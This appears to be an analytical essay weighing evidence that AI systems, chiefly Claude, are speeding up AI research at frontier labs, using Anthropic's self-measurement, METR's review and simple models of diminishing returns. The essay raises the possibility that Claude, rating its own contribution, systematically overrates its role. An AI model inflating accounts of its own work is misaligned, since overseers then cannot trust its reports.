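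An interruption in August provides some evidence that compute was already limiting research at OpenAI. New security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models, and within a week the number of processors assigned to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Researchers used the freed processors for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of experiments waiting for chips. The data cannot show whether the replacement experiments were as valuable.

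### How Anthropic measured Claude's share of the work

In September Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude rated the result on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). Anthropic describes work as "led" by AI at level 4, where AI does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise.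 More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none of it reached level 5.

Claude both gathered the evidence and judged it, which is a weakness. If Claude systematically overrates its own role, a second copy may make the same mistake. Comparing its ratings with those of independent people on a sample of tasks would help check for this bias.

The rise from 1% to 26% may also make the change in ability look more sudden than it was. This kind of index counts the tasks above a threshold, so it can rise quickly when many tasks are just below it. If the degree of AI involvement follows a bell curve across tasks, going from 1% to 26% takes a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations, and a second shift of the same size would bring the share to 85%. The index could therefore jump in 2027 without any acceleration in the underlying ability. It would then have to flatten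 as it approached 100%, which would not be evidence of a wall.

Anthropic has tested judgement more directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test that compares Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. This fits the improvement in research taste that Jaffe and Sherburn measured with TasteVal. However, if the difficult moments include many where the researcher made a poor choice, Claude could do well on them and still be the worse researcher overall.

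### Tasks with clear answers

Most of these measurements are weighted toward work that is easy to score. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and OpenAI's September success rates cover tasks with a known outcome. The measurements would therefore look much the same if AI were getting better only at that kind of work.

This objection limits what the figures show, but the acceleration still matters, because a laboratory that solves scored problems faster can train better coding agents and run more experiments, which helps the rest of its research. The objection would be much stronger if there had been no progress on work without clear answers. Anthropic says Claude's success rate on its hardest and least-specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But these are still coding tasks, and the figure comes from Anthropic's own systems.

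METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy for its best models, the same problem METR has had with its own time-horizon tests.

### The companies' interest in the results

Tom's Hardware pointed out in June that Anthropic's figures were self-reported and unaudited, and came days after the company filed to go public. A company selling shares benefits if investors think its product is helping to build a better one. METR's assessment also came just before the share sale. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing for its stock-market debut.

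However, laboratories also have a reason to give low estimates. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met when progress is twice as fast as before and AI is plausibly the cause. A high estimate therefore brings scrutiny as well as attention from investors. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. The private version of the company's risk report was less definite, and the public statement made the acceleration sound smaller. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

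METR is fairly independent of Anthropic, but not perfectly so. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Still, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a conclusion that was unwelcome to Anthropic, that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold.

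The result also surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was making its staff four times as fast.

### A lasting change or a one-off gain

A single much better model would raise the scores once without changing how fast they rise afterward. Mowshowitz says the public models alone could fit this explanation, with a jump at Claude Mythos and little change otherwise. Scores for newer, unreleased models make it less convincing because they continue along the steeper line. But a runaway feedback loop would make the line keep getting steeper, so a single increase in slope is not enough to show one.

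The public index has shown a change of this kind before, when a new method raised the pace. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The new pace then held steady for about two years. In September 2026, Epoch AI described the trend since the first reasoning model as a straight line of 14 points a year.

Reinforcement learning may have supplied another one-time gain. While it used only a small part of a laboratory's training compute, the laboratory could expand it much faster than its total supply of chips. Raising its share from 1% to 50% is a fiftyfold increase, but after that the share can only double. *METR Time Horizons* predicted for this reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures for each kind of training and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but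 readers cannot check how it ruled out the expansion of reinforcement learning as the explanation.

Automating the easy part of research could also produce a temporary gain. In the standard model of falling returns, suppose that AI multiplies research effort by *m* once and then gives no further help. Other effort keeps growing 3.2-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI. After *t* years, software improves faster than its old rate by a factor of

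1 / (1 − (1 − 1/*m*)/3.2^*t*)

The table is based on a threefold boost to software progress and the assumption that software supplied half of all progress before the boost. The overall pace therefore doubles at first.

| Time since the boost | Pace of software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 3 times the old rate | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
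| 2 years | 1.07 times | 1.03 times |

The pace falls back because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. Over the first year, the overall pace would average about 1.4 times the old rate. METR's main estimate of 1.9, with a lower bound of 1.5, is therefore some evidence against a single boost in October 2025, although several of its alternative analyses are consistent with one. AI's help more likely grew during the year, as the rise in Claude's share of the work also suggests. That help could still stop growing once AI has taken over all the tasks it can do well.

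### What each position predicts for the next year

If search makes a lasting wall unlikely, the pace of AI research should keep rising in 2027. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of the year and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end. Cotra argues that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The view that search makes a lasting wall unlikely also implies that OpenAI's 25% success rate on inference code should rise quickly, since a computer can test whether such code is fast and correct. Supporters of this view would find it hard to explain a rate that was still low a year from now.

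Another year of rising benchmark scores would be consistent with the view that automated AI research will stall without new insight. That view implies that the human part of the work will stop shrinking. Agents would still do little high-level planning, and people would still need to choose the direction for the most important parts of model training. The overall speedup would level off however many agents a laboratory ran, because the time people take to make those choices would limit it.

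If returns fall but there is no wall, AI research is unlikely to stop or to accelerate out of control. Companies would spend several times as much on AI labor to keep the pace near double its old rate, and the pace would slow whenever that spending, the supply of chips or the quality of the models grew too slowly. Naam's estimate that the feedback is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself leads to the same expectation. A pace of three or four times the old rate by late 2027, without faster growth in compute or staff, would be strong evidence against this expectation.
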